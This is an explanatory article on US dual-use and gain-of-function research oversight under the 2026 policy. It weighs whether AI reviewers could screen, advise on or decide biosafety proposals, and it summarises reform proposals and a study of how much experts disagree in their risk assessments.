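# Could AI systems judge dual-use research proposals better than current biosafety review?

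## How risky biology proposals are reviewed, and what an AI reviewer would do

Dual-use research is scientific work whose results could be used for harm as well as good. Loosely defined, this covers most of biology, so governments single out a narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no change, to cause serious harm. Before such a project starts, committees at universities and funding agencies read a written proposal and help decide whether it may go ahead and under what conditions. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can now read the same documents and return a verdict with reasons. Whether their verdicts would be better than the committees' depends first on what the committees have to decide, and the US rules on that changed in July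 2026.

### The basic terms

A survey of which farms have let their livestock vaccinations lapse is a mild example of dual use. Vets can use it to send doses where herds need them, but someone who wanted to damage farming could use it to find unprotected herds. The risk comes from the survey's results, since carrying it out endangers nobody. It would probably not count as dual-use research of concern (DURC), because such a person would need much more than this information to do serious harm.

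*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes gain-of-function research as work in which researchers alter an organism's genes to create a new trait or strengthen an existing one. Bacteria given the human insulin gene so that they produce insulin for people with diabetes have gained a function in this sense. The controversy concerns a small part of the field, in which scientists change a microbe in ways that could make it more dangerous. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures before an outbreak, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP's infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

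Biosafety and biosecurity are easy to confuse, and some languages, including Spanish, use the same word for both. Biosafety prevents accidental exposure or release, for example with a ventilated cabinet that draws air away from a technician's face. Biosecurity prevents theft, misuse and deliberate release, for example with a lock on the freezer and a log of who opened it. The livestock survey raises only a biosecurity question. Reviewers of a risky proposal have to consider both, and an expert in one is often not an expert in the other.

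### How the American rules grew

US biosafety review was originally concerned with accidents. In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together in the laboratory. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) traces much of today's biosafety framework to those guidelines. Every institution that takes NIH money and does such work must have its own institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to review the experiments and the containment they need. Since June 2025, each IBC has also had to post its meeting minutes online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

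Rules on misuse came later. A 2012 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) covered oversight by federal agencies, and a 2014 policy extended oversight to research institutions. Each institution had to form an institutional review entity (IRE) to assess dual-use risk. According to GAO, both policies applied to certain experiments with specified agents and toxins.

Research on potential pandemic viruses was reviewed separately. In autumn 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 the White House science office recommended that departments set up a special pre-funding review for projects likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential.

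A May 2024 policy combined the two tracks, but it never became established practice. West and Bohn (2025) report in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* that NIH published its instructions for carrying out the policy on 10 January 2025. Four months later, an executive order called for a new policy to replace it, and NIH also suspended or ended a number of projects under that order.

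The U.S. Government's new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies. The policy replaces the list with what it calls a risk-based approach. With a list, a clerk can settle much of whether the rules apply by looking up the organism's name, but any danger that nobody thought to write down gets through. Under the 2026 policy, somebody has to predict what an experiment could lead to, which makes review more demanding for both humans and machines.

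### What the 2026 policy covers

The policy bars federal money for two kinds of work. One is international research of concern, where the rules turn mostly on which country hosts the research and who takes part. The other is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and most of the scientific judgement falls there. Research with a biological agent counts as DGOF if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

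1. making the agent more harmful (this includes creating mirror organisms, which are built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules);
2. weakening the body's useful immune response to it, or the vaccine against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs and other treatments, or escape detection;
4. making it hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
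6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The second condition is that the research could have significant negative consequences for society. This excludes much ordinary microbiology that would otherwise qualify because it involves something on the list. For example, a plant scientist who gets a mild petunia virus to grow in another garden flower has changed the range of hosts it infects, but this won't affect hospitals or grain markets. The U.S. Government policy's examples of significant consequences include a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The release of hazardous information can also count.

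The policy sets two thresholds for how likely an outcome must be. For DGOF research, which no agency may fund, the risk must be "substantial", a term the policy does not define. The lower threshold is for potential DGOF research, which could have one of the seven outcomes and which an agency may fund after outside review. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with the relevant expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that those experts would call technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The policy gives no percentage for either threshold, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation find the wording vague.

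The test depends on what experts would expect the organism to do, not on what it would actually do. An AI system that forecast biology better than any virologist could therefore misapply the policy if it foresaw something that virologists in general would not expect. Anyone checking how well a system applied the test would have to compare it with a group of experts, so the test can be no more precise than their agreement allows.

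### One proposal under the new rules

Suppose a university laboratory wants federal money to find out why a vaccine for farmed birds protects less well than it used to. Three of the planned experiments compare stored samples. A fourth would alter the virus, which is mild, and might unintentionally make it more resistant to the vaccine. The project would go through the steps set out in the U.S. Government policy.

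Before applying, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide whether any of the work is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. Here the fourth experiment might produce the second outcome on the list, so the investigator takes the proposal to the university's IRE. The IRE needs at least five members with enough life-science expertise to review such work, none of whom may have a conflict of interest in the research. The investigator and the IRE write an initial risk-benefit analysis, which must consider possible consequences for society. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, with legal penalties if it is not.

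The policy encourages universities to include local residents and IBC members in the IRE but does not require them to. University of North Texas Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which it approved in January under the earlier rules, draws the IRE's members from the IBC but leaves out the community members whom an IBC must have.

At the funding agency, staff check the attestation and look for potential DGOF research that the investigator and the university failed to identify. If the agency is seriously considering the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must describe changes to the experiments that ensure no DGOF research takes place. It also lists safeguards such as cybersecurity, restricted laboratory access, and a warning to journals before the team submits a paper. The bird-vaccine team might agree to run its fourth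 experiment on a strain that cannot reproduce. It might instead agree to replace the experiment with a computer model, since the policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless an entity of concern is involved.

The file then goes to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single body for the whole government. Its members are officials and specialists in fields from molecular biology and clinical medicine to law enforcement and ethics, and the intelligence and defence agencies can contribute what they know. The ITPRB aims to answer within 90 days, or 30 under an expedited procedure for declared emergencies and matters critical to national security. It makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Some members of Congress want a stronger body. GAO mentions two bills from March 2025 that would set up an independent board to review and approve federal funding for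 high-risk research. In September 2025, the U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, was ready for the full Senate.

If the agency funds the project, the IRE checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan and that the plan still fits the work. If the risk grows, the investigator must halt the work and report the change. If the work may have become DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

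Most proposals will never undergo a risk-benefit analysis or ITPRB review. An investigator who sees no danger attests to that, and the proposal skips both steps unless the university or the agency disagrees. As a further check, the ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of these negative attestations each year. A miss, meaning a proposal of concern that passes unflagged, therefore seems most likely at the first step, when there are the most proposals and the person judging each one is the investigator who wants the grant. A false alarm, meaning a harmless proposal that someone flags, leads to paperwork and months of waiting later in the process.

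Much of this review system may not be operating yet. Counting from 20 July, the agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the ITPRB and until 17 November to issue guidance, although the policy's opening section allows 180 days for guidance and a later section allows 120. As of early December, neither the body nor the guidance seems to have appeared in public, though officials could have one or both ready. NIH's notice on the policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps laboratories' flagged projects on hold until both are in place. Universities have their own deadline. Staff at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln can expect full implementation there by 17 January 2027, according to the university's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers*.

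NIH is meanwhile rewriting the older part of the system, which focuses on accidents. Its draft policy, released on 19 August 2026, would replace the recombinant-DNA guidelines and widen their scope from engineered genetic material to all biohazards in laboratory biomedical research, including toxins, prions and natural microbes that cause human disease. At any institution that receives NIH funding, the policy would also cover projects that NIH doesn't fund. NIH intends it to reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Institutions would give NIH a written assurance, valid for four years, instead of yearly updates on IBC membership, according to the table of changes from NIH (2026). The comment period closed on 19 October. NIH does not appear to have published a final version yet, and the rules would take effect six months after it does.

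Outside the United States, review is patchier. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, compares the main international instruments and finds that none is sufficient on its own. The World Health Organization's 2022 framework covers the life sciences broadly and includes guidance on screening for DURC, but it is not binding. ISO 35001, an international standard for managing laboratory risk, is also voluntary, and poorer countries may not be able to afford certification. The European Union's dual-use regulation is binding law, but it concerns exports more than laboratory work. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty, has no mechanism for verifying compliance. The paper also covers the national approaches of Denmark, Uganda and the United States, which vary greatly in scope and legal force. An AI reviewer might help most where an institution has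 no experienced committee, but many such places also have no rules for it to apply.

### Three judgements inside one review

To review the bird-vaccine proposal is to make three different judgements about it.

One task is classification, which means deciding whether the proposal falls under the definition. This requires both reading rules and forecasting. The reviewer must judge whether virologists would expect a more than trivial chance that the fourth experiment weakens the vaccine's effect, and whether the poultry trade could then suffer badly enough to count. Two reviewers with the same text and definition can compare their answers, and a third party can work out where they disagreed.

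Reviewers must also judge whether the benefits are worth the risks. Virology alone cannot settle this. Farmers would gain from a better vaccine while the laboratory's neighbours carried some of the risk, and someone has to decide how to weigh that benefit against that risk. The evidence is also limited. GAO found broad consensus that gain-of-function research of concern can pose safety and security risks, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines and treatments. Refusing a proposal can also do harm. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness.

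The 2026 policy settles part of this question in advance by barring agencies from funding DGOF research, however promising it looks. But the definition of DGOF has a footnote instructing reviewers to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm to society. Classification therefore depends partly on benefit, and a reviewer may make a value judgement while believing they are only applying a definition.

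The remaining judgement is which precautions would be enough. GAO describes how the health department's agencies decide this. They assess the risks of the pathogen and the experiment, then whether the proposed precautions are adequate and appropriate, and they can reject a project if precautions cannot deal with the risk. Some of the knowledge this requires is in federal manuals, which set out good practice at length. But the safety of a plan also depends on whether the ventilation works, whether staff follow their training, and who actually has a key to the lab. An IBC member can visit the lab to check, while an AI system that reads only the proposal has to rely on what the applicant says.

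A reviewer can be good at one of these judgements and poor at another. A language model trained on the virology literature might classify proposals well but lack information about the building where the work would be done. A committee of the researchers' colleagues might know the building thoroughly but like the project too much to weigh its benefits objectively. Researchers therefore need to specify which judgement they mean before they can test the claim that AI systems review better than committees.

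### The jobs an AI reviewer could hold

An AI reviewer is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that reads a proposal and returns a risk judgement with reasons. In the simplest version, its operators give it the policy's definitions and the text of the proposal. It then estimates how likely and how bad each of the seven outcomes would be, one at a time, before reaching a verdict. A more elaborate system could search the scientific literature, look up earlier decisions or ask the investigator questions. Any of these systems would need protections for confidential material, as human reviewers do. The 2026 policy suggests non-disclosure agreements for people on an IRE.

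The policy gives AI no role in review. It directs the White House science office to convene a group that will monitor advances where biology and AI meet. However, it does not forbid a committee from using an AI system as an aid, and such a system could do several jobs.

| Job | What the AI reviewer would do | What could follow from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness checker | Confirm that the attestation, staff list and plans are present and agree with one another | An incomplete file reaches the committee, which can send it back |
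| Drafting assistant | Help the investigator and the IRE to write the risk-benefit analysis | The draft leaves out a danger, and readers may not think of it unprompted |
| Screener | Read every proposal, including those with a negative attestation, and flag some for people to examine | A proposal of concern passes with no more scrutiny than the ordinary checks give it |
| Second reader | Give a verdict after the committee has recorded its own | The committee wastes time on a false alarm, or takes false comfort from agreement |
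| Adviser | Recommend a verdict before the committee or agency decides | People follow bad advice |
| Monitor | Compare progress reports with the mitigation plan between annual checks | A project drifts into riskier work until the next check |
| Adjudicator | Make the decision that binds the applicant | A dangerous project goes ahead, or a valuable one stops |

Using AI as a screener would most directly address the weak point in the 2026 process. The ITPRB may audit at most a quarter of negative attestations, and it picks them at random because people cannot read everything. Software could screen all of them, so the ITPRB or the agencies could spend their time on the proposals that looked doubtful. The system would be useful if it caught some proposals that would otherwise reach no committee, without raising so many false alarms that people ignored them. It could do this without being better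 than a committee.

The second reader and the adviser might run identical software. The only difference is whether committee members write down their own view before they see the software's verdict. This matters because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Members who see the verdict first may end up endorsing it, while those who have already written down a view can compare the two.

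If a screener passes a proposal and nobody else reads it carefully, the screener has in practice made the decision, even if its official role is only to screen. A university might arrange this openly by letting an AI system clear the plainly harmless proposals and sending the rest to people. Any risky proposal that the system wrongly cleared would then get no human review, although its operators could truthfully say that it never approved anything it had marked as risky.

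The existing rules would allow an AI to do every job in the table except, probably, adjudicator. Investigators and university officials must sign for what they submit, an IRE must have at least five members with relevant expertise, and the ITPRB must name the officials and specialists who sit on it. These requirements all presuppose humans in those roles. An AI adviser would have much the same formal position as the ITPRB, which examines the file and makes a recommendation that the funding agency can reject.

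## Three views on who should decide

Existing US rules leave room for an AI adviser, but people disagree about whether AI should make the decisions. One possible view is that AI systems should make most of them. Many specialists in research ethics would let AI assist but insist that people decide. Many biosafety professionals say little about AI reviewers and want to repair the institutions by creating an independent agency, funding committees better and making the rules clearer.

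Much of the writing on AI review is about institutional review boards (IRBs), which review research on human participants and are called research ethics committees in many countries. Like biosafety committees, they are usually local panels that read a proposal before the work starts. But IRBs mainly protect volunteers, who can refuse to take part, while an escaped pathogen could infect people who had never heard of the experiment. An argument about AI review that holds for IRBs may therefore not hold for biosafety committees.

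### AI systems should make most of the decisions

Nobody seems to have published an argument for letting AI make all these decisions. The writers who come closest want AI to assist a committee, but some of their premises would support giving it a larger role. The strongest case for AI decisions starts from those premises.

In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) propose language models built specially for ethics review. They argue that institutional review boards (IRBs) are inconsistent because they interpret regulations very differently. One board may send a study to a full meeting while another exempts a very similar study. Boards often have no searchable record of past decisions, so members can contradict an earlier ruling without knowing it. If biosafety committees have the same fault, two universities could give opposite answers to the same bird-vaccine proposal. A single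 AI system with the same instructions at both universities could, in principle, apply one standard.

Committees are also short of time. IRB offices are often understaffed, according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, and poorly written applications slow them down further. Software can read a whole file, appendices included, as soon as it arrives. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that committees may face many more proposals as AI systems start to generate them. It suggests automating compliance checks for low-risk studies that follow a template and leaving complex protocols on sensitive subjects to people. If nobody rereads the studies that pass these checks, software could end up making most of the decisions.

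Reviewers' own interests can also affect their judgement. A committee member may be judging a friend's project, or one whose grant helps to pay for the department. An AI system has no friends in the department and no salary, but its training data or its owner's instructions may still bias it towards some outcomes. Joel Seah, who co-wrote the paper *Chat-IRB?*, argues in a SPIRIT interview of the same title that this kind of bias is easier to deal with. Telling people that they are biased may not change how they judge, whereas developers can monitor and audit an AI system's outputs and retrain the model.

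The most direct argument for deference concerns expertise. In a conference talk, Seah (2025), in *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*, set it out in steps:

1. Research ethics committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgements.
2. This takes moral expertise, meaning the knowledge and skill to identify and weigh competing moral considerations.
3. Most committees lack it, because they appoint scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people but few ethicists.
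4. There are good reasons to believe that certain AI systems will have more of it than most committees do.

A biosafety version would replace moral expertise with knowledge of microbes and how people might misuse them. An institutional review entity (IRE) needs only five members, and perhaps none has worked on the virus in question.

Seah concludes only that committees should use such systems for assistance. But if the AI system is the better judge, it is hard to see why the committee should have the last word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system judges 90 out of 100 proposals correctly, a committee judges 80 correctly, and they disagree on 20. The AI system is then right on 15 of those and the committee on five. If the committee always follows its own verdict, correct decisions fall from 90 to 80. It can improve on the AI system only if more than half of its overrides are correct,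 so it has to recognise when the system is wrong. Seah asks in the SPIRIT interview what happens when reviewers lack the expertise to do that. With such a committee, requiring human approval might add only delay and errors.

This sum counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In biosafety a miss can be far worse, so it might be sensible to let even a weaker committee stop a project the software cleared. A defender of AI decisions could accept that, and could also let people write the standard, hear appeals and decide the cases the software marked as uncertain, with AI still making most of the decisions.

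One member of ABSA International, the biosafety profession's main association, has proposed making a machine's output binding. Researchers would enter the properties of a biological agent into a national online tool and receive a mandatory minimum biosafety level, which is a standard set of laboratory precautions. The aim was to end "negotiation" between scientists and managers over safety. The proposal is one of the anonymous survey comments that ABSA International (2026) attached to a submission to NIH without adopting them as its own positions, and only one other respondent endorsed it. A simple flowchart could do this without a language model, but the case for AI decisions uses the same reasoning, that people with an interest in the result should not be able to bargain over it.

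That case depends almost entirely on the claim that AI systems judge better than committees. Seah supports the claim by analogy, equating a comprehensive collection of ethics material with an expert's knowledge, and the model's reasoning abilities with an expert's skills. The analogy makes the claim plausible, but only testing could establish it. Seah also accepts that committees should appoint more ethicists, and defends deferring to AI only until they do.

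The *Chat-IRB?* design would also have to change. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want to train each model partly on one institution's past decisions, which they expect to make that institution more consistent over time. They warn that this may not make different boards agree, especially about subjective harms such as damage to a participant's reputation. A single national standard would need a system trained mainly on common rules, which might have less information about each laboratory. Their plan also trains the model on cases where its answer differed from the committee's final decision, and treats the committee's decision as correct. Anyone who thinks committees judge badly would need another source of corrections.

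### AI may assist, but people must decide

Around the start of 2024, Chen, Holub and Tice interviewed nine biosecurity experts and estimated that language models had high potential to take over about half of the experts' tasks, including reviewing safety forms. They suggested building a tool to assess whether a project could be dual-use research of concern, and an "AI lab safety officer". The experts complained that the models of the time gave shallow and inaccurate answers.

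Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, argue in detail that AI should only assist IRBs, animal research committees and institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). Some of them work for Advarra, a company that provides research review, so they have a professional interest in the question, although such a company could also profit from automation.

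Their central claim is that research oversight involves value judgements that people should not outsource. In the bird-vaccine case, even a perfect forecast of the odds would not settle how much risk to the laboratory's neighbours is acceptable for the sake of the farmers' gain. On this view, an AI system could produce an answer but has no right to impose one. The Conversation's *AI could transform ethics committees* similarly distinguishes carrying out the tasks of a review from making an ethics decision. Software might find every problem in a protocol, but someone would still have to decide whether the work should go ahead.

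This argument is strongest when reviewers weigh benefits against risks. It is weaker when they classify a proposal, because whether virologists would expect a virus to become resistant to a vaccine is mostly a factual question. A supporter of AI decisions could also reply that people can write their value judgements into the rules in advance and leave software to apply them. That works as long as the people writing the rules foresee the conflict.

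Hosseini and colleagues also argue that biosafety review depends on where the work will happen. An IBC has to assess the training and supervision of staff, the facilities, the protective equipment and the plan for dealing with a spill. Universities differ in their facilities, funding and tolerance for risk, so precautions that suit a project at one may be wrong at another. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose adding missing local information to the material that the model can search. This would work for a ventilation cabinet's maintenance record, but less well for a new technician's fear of asking questions, which nobody is likely to have written down.

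An IBC must include at least two members from outside the institution who represent the interests of the surrounding community and its environment. Hosseini and colleagues say that AI cannot replace these members. A model could list the objections that residents usually raise, but residents would not have chosen it and could not meet it locally and argue with it, and it would not fall ill if something escaped. However, this argument fits accident review better than dual-use review as the US now organises it, because an IRE does not have to include local residents.

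Mistakes in review are also harder to catch than mistakes in published papers. Readers can spot an AI-generated error in a journal, but applications to committees stay private, so an error may go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt. This is somewhat less true of biosafety now that IBCs post their minutes online, though minutes contain much less than a full application. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of Ellen Roche, who died in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators partly blamed an inadequate review of earlier research on the drug's risks. The case shows how much harm a poor review can do, but the reviewers were human, and AI might have helped with the literature search. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that people make such mistakes too, but reply that they do so within a system of professional norms and accountability, and that human error does not justify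 tools that introduce more errors or different ones.

The authors do not think a "human in the loop" is enough. They point to AI-assisted papers that got past authors, editors, peer reviewers and copyeditors before journals retracted them. This is a problem for their own position too, because a committee that signs whatever the software recommends has formally decided but added little. They would therefore put people in charge and keep AI out of some tasks altogether. They want federal rules to bar AI systems from voting or counting towards a quorum, the minimum number of members a meeting needs.

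They accept a good deal of AI use within those limits. They recognise that review is expensive (one leading US academic centre spent about $4.5 million on its IRB in 2024) and that human committees are often inconsistent. An IBC could use AI to find similar past applications, so that it decides them consistently, or to compare a proposed genetic change with published results. After the members had finished their review, software could look for inconsistencies and issues they had missed. Once a person had decided that an application needed only a quick review, software could also check that the file was complete. They want institutions to validate such tools and run them on their own computers. They worry that even using AI to sort applications by priority could influence reviewers' opinions and gradually erode their skills.

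Porsdam Mann and colleagues also want people to make the final decisions, so the two groups' practical disagreement is mostly about when to use AI. *Chat-IRB?* proposes that the model write a preliminary review, including a tentative assessment of risks and benefits, for human reviewers to start from. Hosseini and colleagues see more value in using AI after people have reached their own view. If automation bias is strong, this difference could matter more than the groups' agreement that a human should decide.

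Better technology would weaken only part of the argument for human decisions. Hosseini and colleagues write that AI is "currently unable" to assess a project's procedures, staff and facilities comprehensively, but a newer system with access to inspection records might be able to. Some of the IRB evidence they cite comes from a 2024 test of chatbots that included Google Bard, now a very old system. Their points about values, community representation and responsibility would still apply to a system that made no factual mistakes.

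### The institutions need repair first

Gillum, a biosafety professional for more than 30 years and a past president of ABSA, argues in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (2025) that current policy concentrates too much on the proposal. A dangerous-looking project gets attention at the start, while an ordinary one on a common laboratory bacterium is approved. But a routine experiment can change the bacterium in an unexpected way that may make it more harmful, and a junior scientist might not notice. Gillum wants oversight before the work, during it and before publication, with biosafety staff acting more as partners than as police.

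If Gillum is right, even a perfect review of proposals would miss some of the danger. An AI monitor would depend on someone to notice and report the change. Proposals may also become less informative. Gillum says some researchers responded to the 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research by rewriting grant proposals in vague language to avoid review. A more capable reviewer could not recover the details they left out.

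Independence is another concern. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, take five requirements for good oversight from GAO, the federal auditor:

- The overseer is structurally separate from those it oversees.
- It has the access and working knowledge to check compliance.
- It has enough technical experts.
- It gives key information to the people whom the work most affects.
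- It has the authority to enforce its rules.

NIH both funds research and writes safety rules for it, which is hard to reconcile with keeping funding and oversight separate. An AI reviewer would not solve this by itself. If a university or funder chose the model, wrote its instructions and could switch it off, the reviewer would be no more independent than that institution.

A lot of research also falls outside the rules. The US has no single federal law enforcing biosafety and biosecurity beyond the programme that controls specified dangerous agents, according to a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report described by Legis1 (2026). Many other rules apply only to work with federal funding. Gillum and colleagues cite a company in Reedley, California, that was illegally storing human pathogens without proper biosafety and was discovered by chance. An AI reviewer could not have flagged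 the company's work, because the company did not have to submit a proposal.

They propose a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. It would take over rules and programmes that several departments now run, and oversee all life-science research in the country, whoever funds it. It would set laboratory standards, inspect laboratories, keep a register of high-containment facilities, investigate accidents and run a whistleblower hotline. It would also assess the riskiest pathogen projects and decide whether they should go ahead. IBCs would still review and monitor dual-use projects locally. To avoid a conflict of interest, the agency would not conduct or fund high-risk biological research. Gillum added in 2025 that the agency could write shared definitions, since institutions otherwise have to guess what a term such as "highly transmissible" means.

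Other groups want something similar. The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) calls for an agency separate from any body that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. The security non-profit NTI (2025) supports an "agile and independent" agency. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the White House to look for gaps in oversight and ways to consolidate it, and to produce a plan. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) describes the bill as a practical first step.

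Reformers disagree about what the new body should be. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* favours a Life Sciences Research Security Board with rules against conflicts of interest and the power to decide whether agencies may fund risky research. Gillum criticises the Risky Research Review Act, which would create this board, because it focuses on the start of a project and because only one of the nine reviewers would have a biosafety background. An independent board could still have the wrong experts or review projects at the wrong time.

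The profession's own proposals are more modest. In March 2026 ABSA International sent NIH recommendations that drew on surveys of biosafety professionals. It asked for a single way of assessing biological risk, whatever the source of funding, and for IBCs to have authority and resources comparable to those of IRBs and animal research committees. It also wanted training and guidance to reach institutions before new rules took effect. It opposed making an advanced degree or professional credential compulsory for biosafety officers, because this would keep people out of the field. Its plan for review has three tiers:

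| Tier | Who would review the work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | The biosafety officer or a person the IBC chooses; some work would need only registration | Simple cloning of marker genes; well-understood human cell lines |
| Moderate risk | Designated IBC members, without a full meeting | Well-understood changes to moderate-risk microbes; standard protocols for some cell therapies |
| Higher risk | The full IBC, plus any extra federal review | Microbes in the two highest risk groups; organisms resistant to many drugs |

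Zhang likewise recommends matching the level of review to the risk, with standard dual-use questions on application forms, mandatory training for committee members and a national panel to advise on difficult cases. NIH's August 2026 draft moves partly in ABSA's direction, with a wider scope and less paperwork, but whether it covers an institution would still depend on NIH funding.

A tiered system needs somebody to sort the proposals, and the sorting determines how much scrutiny each one gets. If a biosafety officer noticed the three sample comparisons in the bird-vaccine project but missed the experiment that alters the virus, the full committee might never see the proposal. An AI screener could help here. ABSA's recommendations do not mention one, although an anonymous respondent to its survey wanted the new policy to take advantage of AI.

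These reformers mostly discuss AI as a source of new biological risks. None of them seems to argue that AI review must wait until the institutions are better, but their case can be extended to that conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* warns that piecemeal fixes can create an "illusion of progress" while the underlying failures get worse, which is a reason to wait. A university that bought an AI reviewer might feel less pressure to hire a biosafety officer. The same briefing recommends testing new oversight tools before full use and updating them regularly afterwards, like software. An AI reviewer could meet those conditions, so an independent agency might be a good place to run one.

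The main weakness of the repair-first view is how long repair could take. The Federation counts ten years to modernise DURC oversight and thirteen to update guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Gillum and colleagues expect strong political resistance to a new agency, which would need new money as well as transfers from existing departments. One respondent to Gillum, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, warns that the politicisation of biosecurity could undermine any new framework before it is established. Seah's stopgap argument has some force, because committees will have to keep judging proposals during the reforms. An independent agency could also judge badly, since its staff would face the same hard questions about each experiment.

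### Where the views part

Hardly anyone in this debate would object to software that finds a missing page. The disagreement about larger roles comes down to four points.

The three views differ partly on how bad human review is, and why. The case for letting AI decide depends on committees making many errors that better staffing and training could not cheaply fix. Reformers agree that review has serious faults but blame problems with its funding, independence and scope. Hosseini and colleagues accept that committees are inconsistent, but not that software would do better. Two committees can reach different decisions without either being wrong, because a university with an older building may need stricter precautions for the same experiment. A fair test therefore has to give different reviewers the same project in the same setting.

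Another question is whether AI systems are more consistent and more accurate than committees. A system can be consistent without being accurate, as software that approved every proposal would be. The case for letting AI systems decide depends on both being true for the proposals that matter most, which are rare and may look unlike anything in past records. The case for using AI only as an assistant requires much less, since even a system that is worse than a committee overall can catch some problems the committee misses.

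The views also differ on whether applying one standard everywhere is an advantage. If many universities relied on the same model, they could all miss the same danger. Hosseini and colleagues describe a version of this problem, in which a researcher drafts an application with one company's model and the committee reviews it with another model from the same company. Successive checks by the university, the funding agency and the national review body would be worth much less if all three followed the same system's advice.

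The last question is who answers for the decision. Brian Earp, a co-author of *Chat-IRB?*, asks in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* who is ultimately responsible if the AI misses something important. Seah leaves legal liability to lawyers and policymakers, but asks how often anyone has traced harm to a participant back to an IRB's decision. If this almost never happens, human reviewers may be less accountable in practice than advocates of keeping them in charge assume. Reformers could answer that the remedy is an agency that can investigate and punish. Better test scores for AI would not settle this, because a community harmed by an experiment may want somebody to explain the decision and lose their job over it.

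## How far human reviewers disagree about the same project

If biosafety committees already gave the same answer to the same proposal, universities would have less to gain from sharing an AI reviewer. The obvious test is to send one proposal to several committees and compare their decisions, but nobody seems to have published one for dual-use research. In the closest substitute, experienced reviewers each assessed the same few projects alone and disagreed a lot.

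### Eighteen experts and four projects

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) uses projects from the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, in which student teams spend a summer on a project in engineered biology. Between July and November 2021, the researchers, from Stanford University and the iGEM Foundation, surveyed 18 people with experience of assessing biological risks and 49 recent competitors. Participants could assess up to four projects. The experts assessed two each on average, so each project received between 8 and 11 expert assessments.

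The four projects were real. The study calls them "Insect vectors", "Non-canonical AAs" (amino acids outside the usual set), "Immune escape" and "Psilocybin" (the drug in magic mushrooms). A separate group of experts helped pick them in a pilot survey because they were worrying enough to deserve a review and varied enough to get different answers. None involved an organism or experiment on the government's lists, so universities would not have had to review them formally for dual-use risk. The 2026 policy replaced those lists with a judgement about risk, so committees may now see more projects like these.

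Each participant read a packet of four to eight pages, condensed from the team's safety form. They then answered questions about how someone might misuse the work, how likely misuse was and what good the project might do. The questions were adapted from the government's guide to its 2014 dual-use policy. Finally, participants rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and said which of eight safeguards they would recommend, ranging from more training to stopping the project.

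For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five possible scores. Experts saw less risk than students on average (2.3 against 2.9), but their ratings varied no less. Greene and colleagues had expected experts to agree more because they could draw on the same body of knowledge. With only 18 experts, the study could have missed a modest difference in spread, but it found no sign that experience makes reviewers agree more.

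An earlier question in the survey produced an even wider range. Using the government's definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), participants estimated what percentage of current synthetic biology could meet it. The experts' answers ranged from 3 to 100 per cent, although their average of 46 per cent was close to the students' average of 48 per cent.

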